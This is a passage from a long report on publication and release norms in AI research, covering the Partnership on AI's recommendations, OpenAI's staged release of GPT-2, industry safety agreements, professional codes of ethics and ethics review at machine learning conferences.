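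The second choice is to separate the quality of the authors' discussion from the decision about publication. One reason is that a reviewer who can check an algorithm may know little about harassment or fraud. The other is that authors would describe fewer risks if conferences rejected papers because of them. The Partnership wanted to reward candid authors, and warned the risk reviewers not to rely only on what a paper's authors had written.

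### The Partnership's objections to its own advice

The white paper includes a long section on how its recommendations could fail.

One objection is that the recommendations would require more time and money. Authors already struggle to meet conference deadlines, and peer reviewers are overstretched. The rule of proportionate effort limits the extra work on minor papers, but conferences would still have to find and perhaps pay experts for the separate review. The Partnership suggested a database of experts but had no plan for paying them.

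The Partnership also feared that researchers would treat the new requirements as box-ticking and resent them. *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022) reports that most respondents to a survey about the 2020 NeurIPS statements had spent less than two hours on theirs. This suggests that the burden was modest, but also that few had thought deeply about consequences. Proportionate effort could help by sparing most authors a long essay, but it could also encourage box-ticking, because a standard sentence with a standard citation is easy to add without thinking.

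The scheme does not adequately address the danger of false security. A paper may go through an author's reflection, a manager's review and two kinds of peer review without anyone noticing an important risk. Several checks are better than one, but they are not independent if each relies on the team's own account of its work. The Partnership sensibly recommended continuous reflection over a single assessment, but this gives a conference no way to know when it has missed something.

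Separating the two decisions only partly removes the incentive for authors to hide risks. The Partnership did not propose withholding the authors' discussion of consequences from the people who decide which papers to flag. A team that describes in detail how people could abuse its face-swapping method therefore gives reviewers a reason to send the paper for risk review, which delays publication. A less candid team may avoid that delay. Praise from a manager is unlikely to outweigh a missed publication. A conference could reduce the incentive to hide risks by selecting papers for risk review on other grounds, such as their subject, before anyone reads what the authors say about consequences.

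The Partnership identified two related incentives. Companies might discuss minor problems to distract from risks in their main business, and authors might understate their contribution to avoid writing a longer discussion. The second seems less serious, since understating a contribution also reduces a paper's chances of acceptance.

A thorough discussion of misuse might also show criminals how to misuse the research. The Partnership proposed requiring the discussion for review and removing sensitive parts before publication. This works if a conference or journal controls the only public copy. But the first recommendation encourages authors to include the same information in preprints and blog posts, where nobody else will remove the sensitive parts. Authors would have to judge for themselves which details are dangerous, and many feel unqualified to do so.

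The last two objections are that pressure to show a benefit to society could limit scientific freedom by discouraging basic research whose uses nobody can yet foresee, and that people from different cultures may disagree about what counts as harm. The Partnership suggested international human rights law as a common reference. It also stressed that most research is best published as widely as possible and that restrictions should be rare. Most of its recommendations would have researchers disclose more.

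### Risk levels and other unfinished tasks

The Partnership called its recommendations a first step and listed six tasks that remained:

- providing guides and examples to help researchers anticipate consequences
- finding experts who can assess those consequences, perhaps through the database
- exploring an advisory body for AI research
- sorting AI research into risk levels
- reconciling the norms of universities and companies
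- developing common procedures for releasing products

The idea of risk levels comes from biology, where laboratories classify work by biosafety level and take specified precautions at each one. An AI scheme could set a different way of publishing for each level. Funders could then see what kind of work they were paying for, publishers could identify papers for extra review, and researchers would know what the field expected of them. The scheme would also make the separate review less work, because experts could ignore most papers.

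The white paper lists factors that might place research at a higher level. The research might make an activity vastly more scalable, involve vulnerable communities or protected characteristics, or be a major advance in a contentious area. It might also depart radically from the usual machine learning methods, imitate humans or their capabilities, or have applications that could violate rights or weaken institutions. The Partnership called the list incomplete and did not say how many levels there should be or how to combine the factors.

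The face-swapping method could meet at least three of these criteria, since it imitates people, makes an existing abuse easier to repeat and belongs to a contentious area. That would justify extra scrutiny but would not settle whether a conference should publish the code. Other criteria are too broad to distinguish between papers, because much AI research aims to reproduce human capabilities and a radical new method may be harmless. Biosafety levels are easier to apply because they concern identifiable organisms and procedures, and because a laboratory can contain the material it works with, which is not possible with a published method.

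Editors in AI also had no agreed view of risk to follow, whereas journals developing ethical guidelines for stem cell research could draw on the work of an international society in that field.

Reconciling universities and companies involves two problems, the use of safety as a pretext for secrecy and employers' influence over their researchers' papers. To expose that influence, the Partnership suggested that authors disclose their funding more explicitly and report any changes their employer made to a paper, but it did not know how anyone would enforce this.

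### Uptake since 2021

The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* gave the clearest response. Soon after the white paper appeared, it published a supportive editorial and announced that it would require a statement on ethical and societal impact in certain papers. The requirement covers research that identifies or detects people or groups, including work with behavioral and socioeconomic data. It is narrower than the fifth recommendation and might not apply to a face-swapping method that never identifies anyone.

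In its annual report, the Partnership on AI cited the editorial as a result of the white paper. But the journal had been involved in the white paper, whose acknowledgments list Liesbeth Venema of *Nature Machine Intelligence* among the main contributors. The editorial therefore shows that a participant put some of the shared ideas into practice, not that the white paper persuaded anyone new. NeurIPS had already introduced its impact statements in 2020 and announced its checklist in March 2021, so neither was a response to the white paper.

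On February 16, 2022, the Partnership held a workshop for conference organizers with the Canadian research organization CIFAR and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. CIFAR's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022) lists five suggestions for organizers from the meeting. They could combine checklists with open-ended statements, because a checklist helps authors get started but may cause them to overlook anything it omits. They could train reviewers through exercises and make room at conferences for people affected by AI systems. They could also give awards for work that is both technically excellent and ethically sound, which would extend the Partnership's fourth recommendation from managers to conferences. Letting authors revise and resubmit papers, or submit at any time of year, would ease the pressure to publish quickly.

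In December 2022, Srikumar and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Partnership, described a "low uptake" of ethics review and reported that most conferences and journals had not begun it. The leading computer vision conferences, where a paper on face swapping would naturally be submitted, were among those without it. This assessment is credible partly because the Partnership had reason to present its campaign as a success. Srikumar and colleagues called for studies of how authors respond to ethics review, experiments in more areas of AI, and regular meetings where organizers could compare results. They also suggested that conferences could start with a voluntary process.

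A short search found no later output from the Partnership's publication project. In September 2026 the project page still marked its release options and questions for authors as works in progress. The Partnership does not mention publication norms in its annual report for 2025, which covers AI agents, jobs, trust in media and public policy. In November 2026 its home page featured guidance for companies that deploy large AI models, but not the white paper. That guidance addresses the last of the unfinished tasks, the safe release of products. It does not cover the publication of research.

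## Agreements among AI developers on release

The Partnership on AI could only advise, but companies that build large models can also try to set a norm by following it publicly or by signing a joint statement. OpenAI tried the first approach in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, and later signed a joint statement with other developers.

### What OpenAI withheld in 2019

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and could continue almost any passage a user gave it. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. The company released a small version, code for generating text with it, and a technical paper. It withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the full model because it feared people would use them to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and abuse.

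OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the choice was right. It knew that some groups could reproduce the model, but expected few to do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss such systems. It also wanted to give other developers a case to study.

At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main account of the experiment, gives the following sequence.

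| Month in 2019 | Largest version available | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, for research on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing systems with research partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

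Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, so the February version was about a twelfth of the full size.

Four research institutions studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and concluded that extremists could do the same.

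The delay did not produce a reliable defense. OpenAI's detection program recognized about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy in practical use. It released the full model anyway on November 5 (Synced, 2019), partly so that others could work on detection.

### Who followed the example

Several organizations did follow OpenAI. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest version of GROVER, a similar model that wrote news articles. According to an article in Lawfare, they did so partly because of OpenAI's argument. The startup AI21 Labs released only a version of its text generator as large as models already public. Hugging Face, a language software company, also withheld some of its models.

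In August, OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible." It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model.

That changed before the end of the month, when the two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released theirs. Training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided, according to *OpenGPT-2* by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues. They had no previous experience with language modeling. The students adapted the code from GROVER, so a developer that had followed OpenAI's example also made the delay easier for others to undo. The students also argued that defenders needed large models to detect generated text.

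The students also built a substitute for the training data that OpenAI had withheld. In 2023, people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica of GPT-2 but changed his mind after discussions with other researchers. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he acknowledged that his model was much weaker than GPT-2. On one test of predicting text, where a lower score is better, it scored 43.79 and GPT-2 scored 18.67. By withholding it, he therefore gave up less than he had first believed, although he thought the faults were easy to fix and that even the weak model could save someone else work.

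Personal contact may explain some of the difference. OpenAI helped Leahy evaluate his model, whereas Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed. Two cases are weak evidence, but OpenAI also found such contact difficult, often not knowing whom to approach at another organization about unpublished work.

Even with good communication, the more groups that can build a model, the more likely it is that one of them will release it. If five groups can build it and each independently has an 80% chance of holding it back, the chance that all five do so is about one in three. A respected company's example can make each group more willing to hold back, but the model becomes public if even one group releases it.

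### How researchers judged the experiment

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) observed in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the first reaction from academics who study language software was largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI mainly wanted publicity.

By August opinion was more varied. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Peter Eckersley, research director at the Partnership on AI, who called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it achieved little because the model was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent for later models. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but doubted that the release had needed so much publicity. Cohen argued that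 withholding the model had slowed research on countermeasures more than it had slowed replication.

OpenAI monitored websites and forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but no evidence that they were building tools for either. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that states and skilled criminal groups would be harder to observe. The lack of visible misuse may mean that the precaution worked, or that the model was never dangerous enough to need it.

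By November, other developers had released larger models, so withholding GPT-2 protected very little. OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Solaiman and colleagues drew three lessons:

- Developers needed better methods for weighing risks against benefits before publication.
- They needed a simpler way to let outsiders study unreleased models, since OpenAI had negotiated at length with each partner. A shared system could vet researchers once and give them access to several models.
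- Laboratories needed to talk to each other about unpublished work. Before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI had not known whether or how soon others would publish something similar, although the value of waiting depended on it.

Staged release also requires a developer to keep the unreleased parts of a model secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through an online service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days.

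Withholding a model of a given size also becomes less useful as computing gets cheaper. By 2024, anyone could train a model comparable to GPT-2 for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

### The joint principles of 2022

On June 2, 2022, the language model developers OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published a *Joint recommendation for language model deployment*. They based their advice on their experience offering their own models through online interfaces.

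The principles fall under three headings. To prevent misuse, developers should publish rules for users and enforce them, for instance by monitoring activity or limiting how fast anyone can use a model. To reduce accidental harm, they should test their models and document known weaknesses, such as a tendency to write insecure code. Under the third heading, they should consult widely, treat workers with respect, and publicly disclose what they learn about safety and misuse.

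In the last item, which is the closest to a publication norm, the companies called for more disclosure. They did not say when a developer should delay a paper or withhold weights. They hoped the principles would be useful whatever release strategy a developer chose, including open release. So a developer could publish a powerful model immediately without contradicting the principles.

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets no penalty for companies that don't comply and appoints no one to judge whether they have. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements of support, but these did not commit them to anything specific. Percy Liang of Stanford University also welcomed the principles, but wanted more voices from universities and civil society because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

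### The Partnership on AI's deployment guidance

The Partnership on AI dealt with release more directly in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, which it opened for public comment on October 24, 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt for many tasks. Experts from Meta, Microsoft and other organizations helped develop the guidance.

The Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* is an online tool that gives developers recommendations based on the type of model and method of release they select. The methods include publishing the weights, offering access through a hosted service, and using the model only in the company's own products. Developers who release a model in phases are supposed to consult the tool again at each phase.

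The *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* recommends that developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced category, release them in stages and restrict access at first, until they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. OpenAI had experimented with staged release for GPT-2 four years earlier, and the Partnership, which included many of OpenAI's rivals, now recommended it as general practice. The Partnership on AI (2024) also advises developers of restricted frontier models to work with governments, academics and other laboratories to identify new risks and disclose them responsibly.

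However, this is guidance for any developer, not a contract that companies signed. The Partnership cannot inspect an unreleased model or stop its release, so in practice each developer decides for itself when the safeguards are adequate. A company that published the weights of a frontier model on the first day would be ignoring the advice but not breaking a promise to its competitors.

### Sharing findings through the Frontier Model Forum

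The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading developers support. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional subcommittee in June that its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all the member companies signed an agreement on exchanging sensitive information about their most advanced models. This agreement is the closest thing developers have to the sharing among vetted organizations that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2018.

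The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that members may share: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards); attempts by outsiders to steal or tamper with models; and dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

The agreement covers whom a company tells about a finding and leaves the company free to decide whether to publish it. A company can do both. For example, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. This resembles coordinated disclosure, because those researchers may have to fix the same weaknesses in their own models.

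An agreement to share warnings about jailbreaks is easier to sustain than one to withhold models. Each company gains from its rivals' warnings, and describing a jailbreak privately does its business little harm, whereas delaying a model could lose it customers. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often companies shared findings or withheld them.

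Sharing is voluntary, and the full text of the agreement is not public. A participant in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, pointed out that outsiders therefore cannot see how, or whether, the Forum would enforce it. The participant thought private channels could still be valuable, because a company might share sensitive safety research with other laboratories even if it would not publish that research.

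That would help the members but exclude university researchers and smaller developers. In February, the Forum said it planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership. It also planned to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish because they would create information hazards.

### Commitments made in 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published an accord that six American companies had signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The accord includes two important companies, Nvidia and xAI, that the Frontier Model Forum's agreement did not cover because they are not members of the Forum.

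The accord's four points include internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* also lists oversight by company boards. These measures concern how a company supervises its models and affect what it publishes only indirectly. For instance, a company might delay a release because of a danger found in an audit. The phrase "morally binding" suggests that a company that broke the accord would mainly face criticism. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regarded the accord as a positive step towards self-regulation that left other questions of governance unanswered.

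The newest joint commitment is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reported on December 4, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that the signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Like the White House accord, the principles address AI development in general. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made a joint statement on a much narrower subject, cryptography.

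### What an agreement can ask of a rival

More large developers have joined these agreements over time, but most of the agreements contain few commitments about publication. Only the Partnership's guidance recommends holding a model back, and no company had to sign it. None of the corporate agreements would cover students like Gokaslan and Cohen, or a foreign company that had not joined. Brown's replica is the clearest evidence that this gap matters, since the students broke no commitment when they published it.

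The agreements may still delay publication when only a few companies can afford to build a model and all of them take part. That condition held only briefly for GPT-2. It is more likely to hold for the most expensive new models, at least until another developer catches up.

An agreement would be stronger if staying outside it put developers at a disadvantage. The Frontier ModelForum does this to a modest degree, since non-members miss warnings about weaknesses in their own models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a more ambitious body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and its power comes largely from a US law that requires most brokers dealing with the public to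 belong. The AI companies hope to launch their authority by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless a law or their customers required membership, other developers could decline to join and publish as they pleased.

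## Professional codes of ethics in computing

A professional code of ethics applies to individuals, so it could cover a university researcher or student whom no agreement among developer companies covers. A professional society writes down its members' duties, and people accept them when they join or renew. If someone reports a breach, the society can investigate and punish the member, at worst by expulsion. Kremer explains in *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues* that associations have traditionally used codes to establish their status as a profession and to convince the public that they can regulate themselves.

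The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing in general, and IEEE covers electrical engineering and related fields. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) are more specialized. In practice, the four societies use two codes, IEEE's and ACM's. ACM adopted its current code in June 2018, AAAI adopted a lightly edited version in January 2019, and ACL uses ACM's text with a few substitutions.

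### Duties to avoid harm and duties to share

Neither code has a rule about when to publish hazardous research, but several general duties are relevant. Principle 1.2 of the ACM code (ACM, 2018) is "Avoid harm", with harm defined as "negative consequences, especially when those consequences are significant and unjust." Members must consider the possible effects of a decision beforehand and undo or reduce any harm they cause unintentionally. Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning systems. Under principle 2.9, if misuse is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system."

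Principles 2.5 and 2.9 are mainly about building and deploying systems. The researchers who ran the toxic-molecule exercise deployed nothing, so a critic of their paper would have to rely mostly on the general duty to avoid harm.

Other principles favor openness. Under principle 2.7, members should "share technical knowledge with the public", and ACM lists the vulnerabilities of computer systems among the important subjects to address. Principle 1.5 encourages work on open source software. A researcher who finds a way to hijack AI agents could therefore cite principle 2.7 for publishing it and principle 1.2 for holding it back. ACM tells members to put the public good first but adds that the code "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", so two conscientious members could reach opposite decisions without either clearly breaking it.

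IEEE members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", and to improve society's understanding of technology. Promptly disclosing a crack in a bridge protects people by keeping them off it, but disclosing an information hazard can itself create the danger. Microsoft's protein-design team, for instance, warned DNA synthesis companies months before it told the public. The disclosure clause doesn't specify who must be told, so it is unclear whether this counts as prompt disclosure.

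ACM gives its most specific advice on publication in a fictional case study. Quinn, a medical researcher, builds a tool that links anonymized genetic tests, clinical diagnoses and social media posts. Quinn finds a bug and suggests releasing the source code so that others can check for more. ACM concludes that a public release "could cause harm and would be inadvisable", because others could use the tool to identify patients even if the team kept its own data private. It advises Quinn to consult the ethics review board first and to consider sharing the code only on request, under restricted terms.

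The case shows that the code can support withholding something, but the people at risk are the study's own subjects, whom research ethics already protects. In another case study, closer to the problem of misuse by strangers, an independent researcher demonstrates at a security conference how to interfere with an implanted heart monitor. In its summary, ACM assesses the manufacturer's conduct but not the researcher's decision to demonstrate the attack in public.

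### How a complaint proceeds

ACM had the following procedure in August 2022:

1. Someone submits a complaint that identifies the relevant part of the code, normally within 180 days of the alleged breach.
2. The chair of ACM's ethics committee can reject the complaint, offer the member a way to put things right, or start an inquiry, which ACM tries to finish within six months.
3. If the chair finds a breach, he or she recommends a sanction. The options range from a letter of admonishment to a ban on publishing with ACM or expulsion.
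4. A member who disagrees can have a hearing before ACM's governing council or, if the chair offers it, a panel of three council members. The full council needs a three-fourths majority to impose a sanction.
5. The member has 30 days to appeal. The president used to decide appeals, but ACM now has a committee for them.

The 180-day limit on complaints suits plagiarism better than harm that emerges long after publication. If criminals first use a published method a year after it appears, a complaint about the publication will be late, and the chair can decline to consider it.

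At IEEE, a conduct review committee examines reports of misconduct. Under the bylaws of IEEE (2022), a hearing board then makes findings, which at least two-thirds of the directors voting must uphold. The directors can reduce the recommended sanction but not increase it, and the heaviest sanction is expulsion. At AAAI, the executive council or an appointed committee reviews reports, and expulsion is also the heaviest sanction AAAI names. ACL mentions only "remedial action". Everyone who registers for ACL's 2026 conference agrees to its *Code of Conduct*, under which reports go to a conduct committee or the executive board.

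### What the societies have punished

Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision of the ACM code, said ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous version, but "it didn't happen a lot." He explained that ACM now preferred to talk to people and help them repair any harm, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018).

ACM enforces a separate set of rules for its own journals and conferences much more actively. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* counts 376 complaints under these publication policies from fiscal year 2017 to 2025. ACM had resolved 183 of them and found a violation in 115. The 82 new complaints in 2025 fell into these categories:

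| Alleged violation | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Authorship, including plagiarism | 62 |
| Peer review | 14 |
| Falsification and research misconduct | 3 |
| Coercion, abuse, harassment or retaliation | 2 |
| Conflict of interest | 1 |

None of these categories covers hazardous content, though the penalties can be severe. ACM's *Penalties for Publication Violations* (2023) sets out five levels. The highest includes a five-year ban from ACM venues, a notice to the offender's employer and referral to the ethics committee. ACM can also combine penalties. It banned one person for 25 years over a scheme in which conference organizers added citations of their own work to other people's papers.

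ACM is willing to end someone's publishing career over violations of research integrity. These are easier to establish than wrongdoing in a hazardous publication, since an investigator can compare two texts or check a list of references. To punish a hazardous publication, ACM would have to decide how much harm the author should have foreseen and whether the benefits justified it. ACM also does not investigate publication complaints about work that appeared outside its own venues, which would exclude a paper posted only on arXiv, although its ethics code applies to all of a member's professional activities.

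The other societies' records are similar. AAAI's *Publication Ethics and Malpractice Statement* (2024) first addresses plagiarism and provides for removing any paper that does not meet its standards. IEEE Spectrum's *Notice to Membership* (2023) reports a member's five-year suspension for breaching the IEEE code but does not mention a publication.

None of these records includes a case of a society enforcing its code against a member for publishing something dangerous. Such a case may still exist, because ACM keeps its proceedings confidential and does not have to announce the outcome. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, notes that some people want ACM to disclose more about the violations it finds. A confidential penalty might deter the person who receives it, but other researchers cannot learn from it which publications ACM considers unacceptable.

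### An experiment on whether the ACM code changes decisions

A code could also work without punishment if reading it improved people's decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

Participants imagined they had just become the lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen control group of 34 students and 56 professionals that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the ACM code was the backbone, showed them a short version, and linked to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most based on questions in a developers' forum, and for each chose between two actions or answered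 "unsure".

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code (43%) were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 in the control group (38%). In another scenario, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code and 6 of the 56 in the control group would have copied company data to a personal drive to work at home. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. Excluding two students who appeared not to have read the code properly did not change this result.

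The experiment is good evidence against a large, immediate effect, but with about 50 professionals in each group, it could easily have missed a small one. The control group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested only what the code added to general encouragement. The researchers measured what people said they would do, and the themes they drew from the forum, such as data collection and code quality, did not include publishing research. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and two that found no effect.

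The researchers also noticed that knowing about a scandal might matter more than a list of principles. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case when asked about news stories, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to write it. They had not randomly assigned this knowledge, so the students who followed such news may have cared more about ethics. It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a blog about software research, noted the very small sample but suggested using similar stories as lessons. For publication norms, that would mean teaching researchers about particular releases that went wrong.

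### Why losing membership is not like losing a license

A medical regulator can revoke a doctor's license, and the law then forbids the doctor to treat patients. American states likewise reserve some engineering work, such as approving the plans for many public buildings, for licensed engineers. Regulators in both fields have power because the law requires a license to do this work.

AI researchers do not need to belong to ACM, IEEE, AAAI or ACL. A researcher expelled from ACM could keep the same job, post papers on arXiv and submit them to NeurIPS, which ACM does not run. A ban from ACM's conferences would do more damage in fields such as human-computer interaction, where ACM runs the leading ones. Most AI researchers, though, can avoid the sanction or keep working despite it, so the codes are not binding norms for them.

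Engineers expelled from some professional societies can lose a respected qualification, but most engineering jobs in Britain do not legally require it. In October 2024, for example, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) expelled a member who had held the title of Chartered Engineer and named the person in its *Disciplinary Panel Decisions*.

Even medical licensing would be a poor model for controlling publication, because it governs the treatment of patients. A doctor who loses a license can still write an article about a dangerous drug. For a license to control AI papers, a government would have to forbid unlicensed people to publish them. That would affect students like the two who replicated GPT-2, and it would restrict speech far more than a rule about who may perform surgery.

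### Education and grounds to refuse

Defenders of codes mainly give reasons other than punishment for having them. Emerson Murphy-Hill, one of the experiment's authors, told NC State University (2018) that maintaining an up-to-date code was admirable, even though the team had found no effect on decisions. ACM argues that its code helps people notice who their work could affect, shows newcomers what their peers expect, and encourages them to resist pressure to act unethically.

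ACM proposes teaching these skills through ordinary technical assignments. For example, students writing a program to manage a queue might imagine that it controls how passengers leave an aircraft in an emergency. They would then list the principles that apply and any concerns about using their program in this way. The experiment did not test this kind of teaching, which could work better than a single reading.

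A code can also help an employee refuse an order. Cherri Pancake, ACM's president when it published the 2018 code, recalled a young programmer's reaction to it: "Now I know what to tell my boss". A researcher whose manager wants to publish model weights before anyone has tested them could point to the duty of extraordinary care. This would be more useful than complaining to ACM after the release, when nobody can take the weights back.

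IEEE can also support the employee. In 1977 Virginia Edgerton asked for its help after she lost her job for raising a problem with New York City's police dispatch system. The IEEE board supported her, and ETHW's *First-Hand:IEEE's Concerned Ethics Volunteers CEV* describes hers as the conduct committee's first such case. The bylaws still allow IEEE to publish opinions in support of people whose livelihood is at risk because they followed its code, and to take part in court cases on points of ethical principle. But IEEE is not required to give this support, and Edgerton received it only after she was dismissed.

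These benefits go to people who already want to be careful. A researcher who is determined to publish can ignore the code or cite its duty to share knowledge.

Conferences can give a code more force by applying it to the papers they accept. In 2021 ACL's *Ethics FAQ* told authors that their papers must comply with the code and that acceptance could depend on resolving ethical concerns. NeurIPS has its own code, and security researchers use the Menlo Report, a separate set of principles for research on computer systems. The European machine learning conference ECML PKDD drafted a code in February 2026 that derives from ACM's by way of AAAI's and ICLR's. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) allows the organizers to refuse work at any point if it violates the code and the steering committee agrees. This applies to every author, whether or not they belong to a professional society. But the conference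 expects authors both to make their methods reproducible and to avoid harm, so its organizers still have to decide which duty comes first when a reproducible method is dangerous.

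## Ethics review at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences began asking authors about the harms of their work after a group of computer scientists who had met through ACM's Future of Computing Academy proposed the idea in 2018. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), a reissue of that proposal, calls on peer reviewers to require that papers and grant applications "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative." Most papers already advertised their benefits, so in practice this meant adding the harms.

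### The 2018 proposal

Hecht and colleagues compared computer science to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. They chose peer review as the remedy because reviewers already help decide which papers get published. In many fields, a reviewer could apply the idea to the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

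Under the proposal, researchers who improved a method for generating video would discuss, with citations, its threat to privacy and democratic debate. The group suggested a lenient test, under which researchers should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. This test would have covered deepfakes but could miss new dangers, because journalists cannot have reported a misuse that the paper itself makes possible.

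The group did not want conferences to reject harmful papers. If a project seemed likely to do more harm than good, researchers should describe technologies or policies that might offset the harm. If nothing could offset it, reviewers should be very critical of a grant application, since researchers have no right to public money for work against the public interest. A finished paper should still be published, with a warning about the harm, but a record of harmful projects should make it harder for a researcher to get a job or a promotion, as plagiarism does.

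Hecht and colleagues answered the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology by arguing that researchers already make such predictions when they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as the effect of driverless vehicles on jobs, had been obvious for years. They also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but considered that better than silence. For preprints, the group asked technology journalists to question authors about harms, and some members wanted journalists to stop covering preprints.

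### The broader impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a broader impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and its possible effects on society, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and authors could write that it did not apply if their paper was very theoretical. Reviewers had to check whether the statement was adequate, but a poor one was not in itself grounds for rejection, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021).

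The conference asked broader questions than earlier forms of oversight, but only after the research was finished. Prunkl and colleagues point out that institutional review boards and funders both see a project before it starts, though funders mostly invite applicants to describe benefits. By the time authors submit a conference paper, they can change how they present the research more easily than what they did.

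Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the conference proceedings. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", and about 10% of papers opted out in this or a similar way. The subject of a paper made a large difference:

| Subject area | Papers that opted out | Average length in words |
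|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Authors also wrote more about benefits than harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted 4.6 synonyms of "positive" in the average statement and 3.6 of "negative". They called this a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a medical use, without using any of these words. But the result is consistent with that of Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 of the statements closely and found that some authors left out harms and others denied that there were any.

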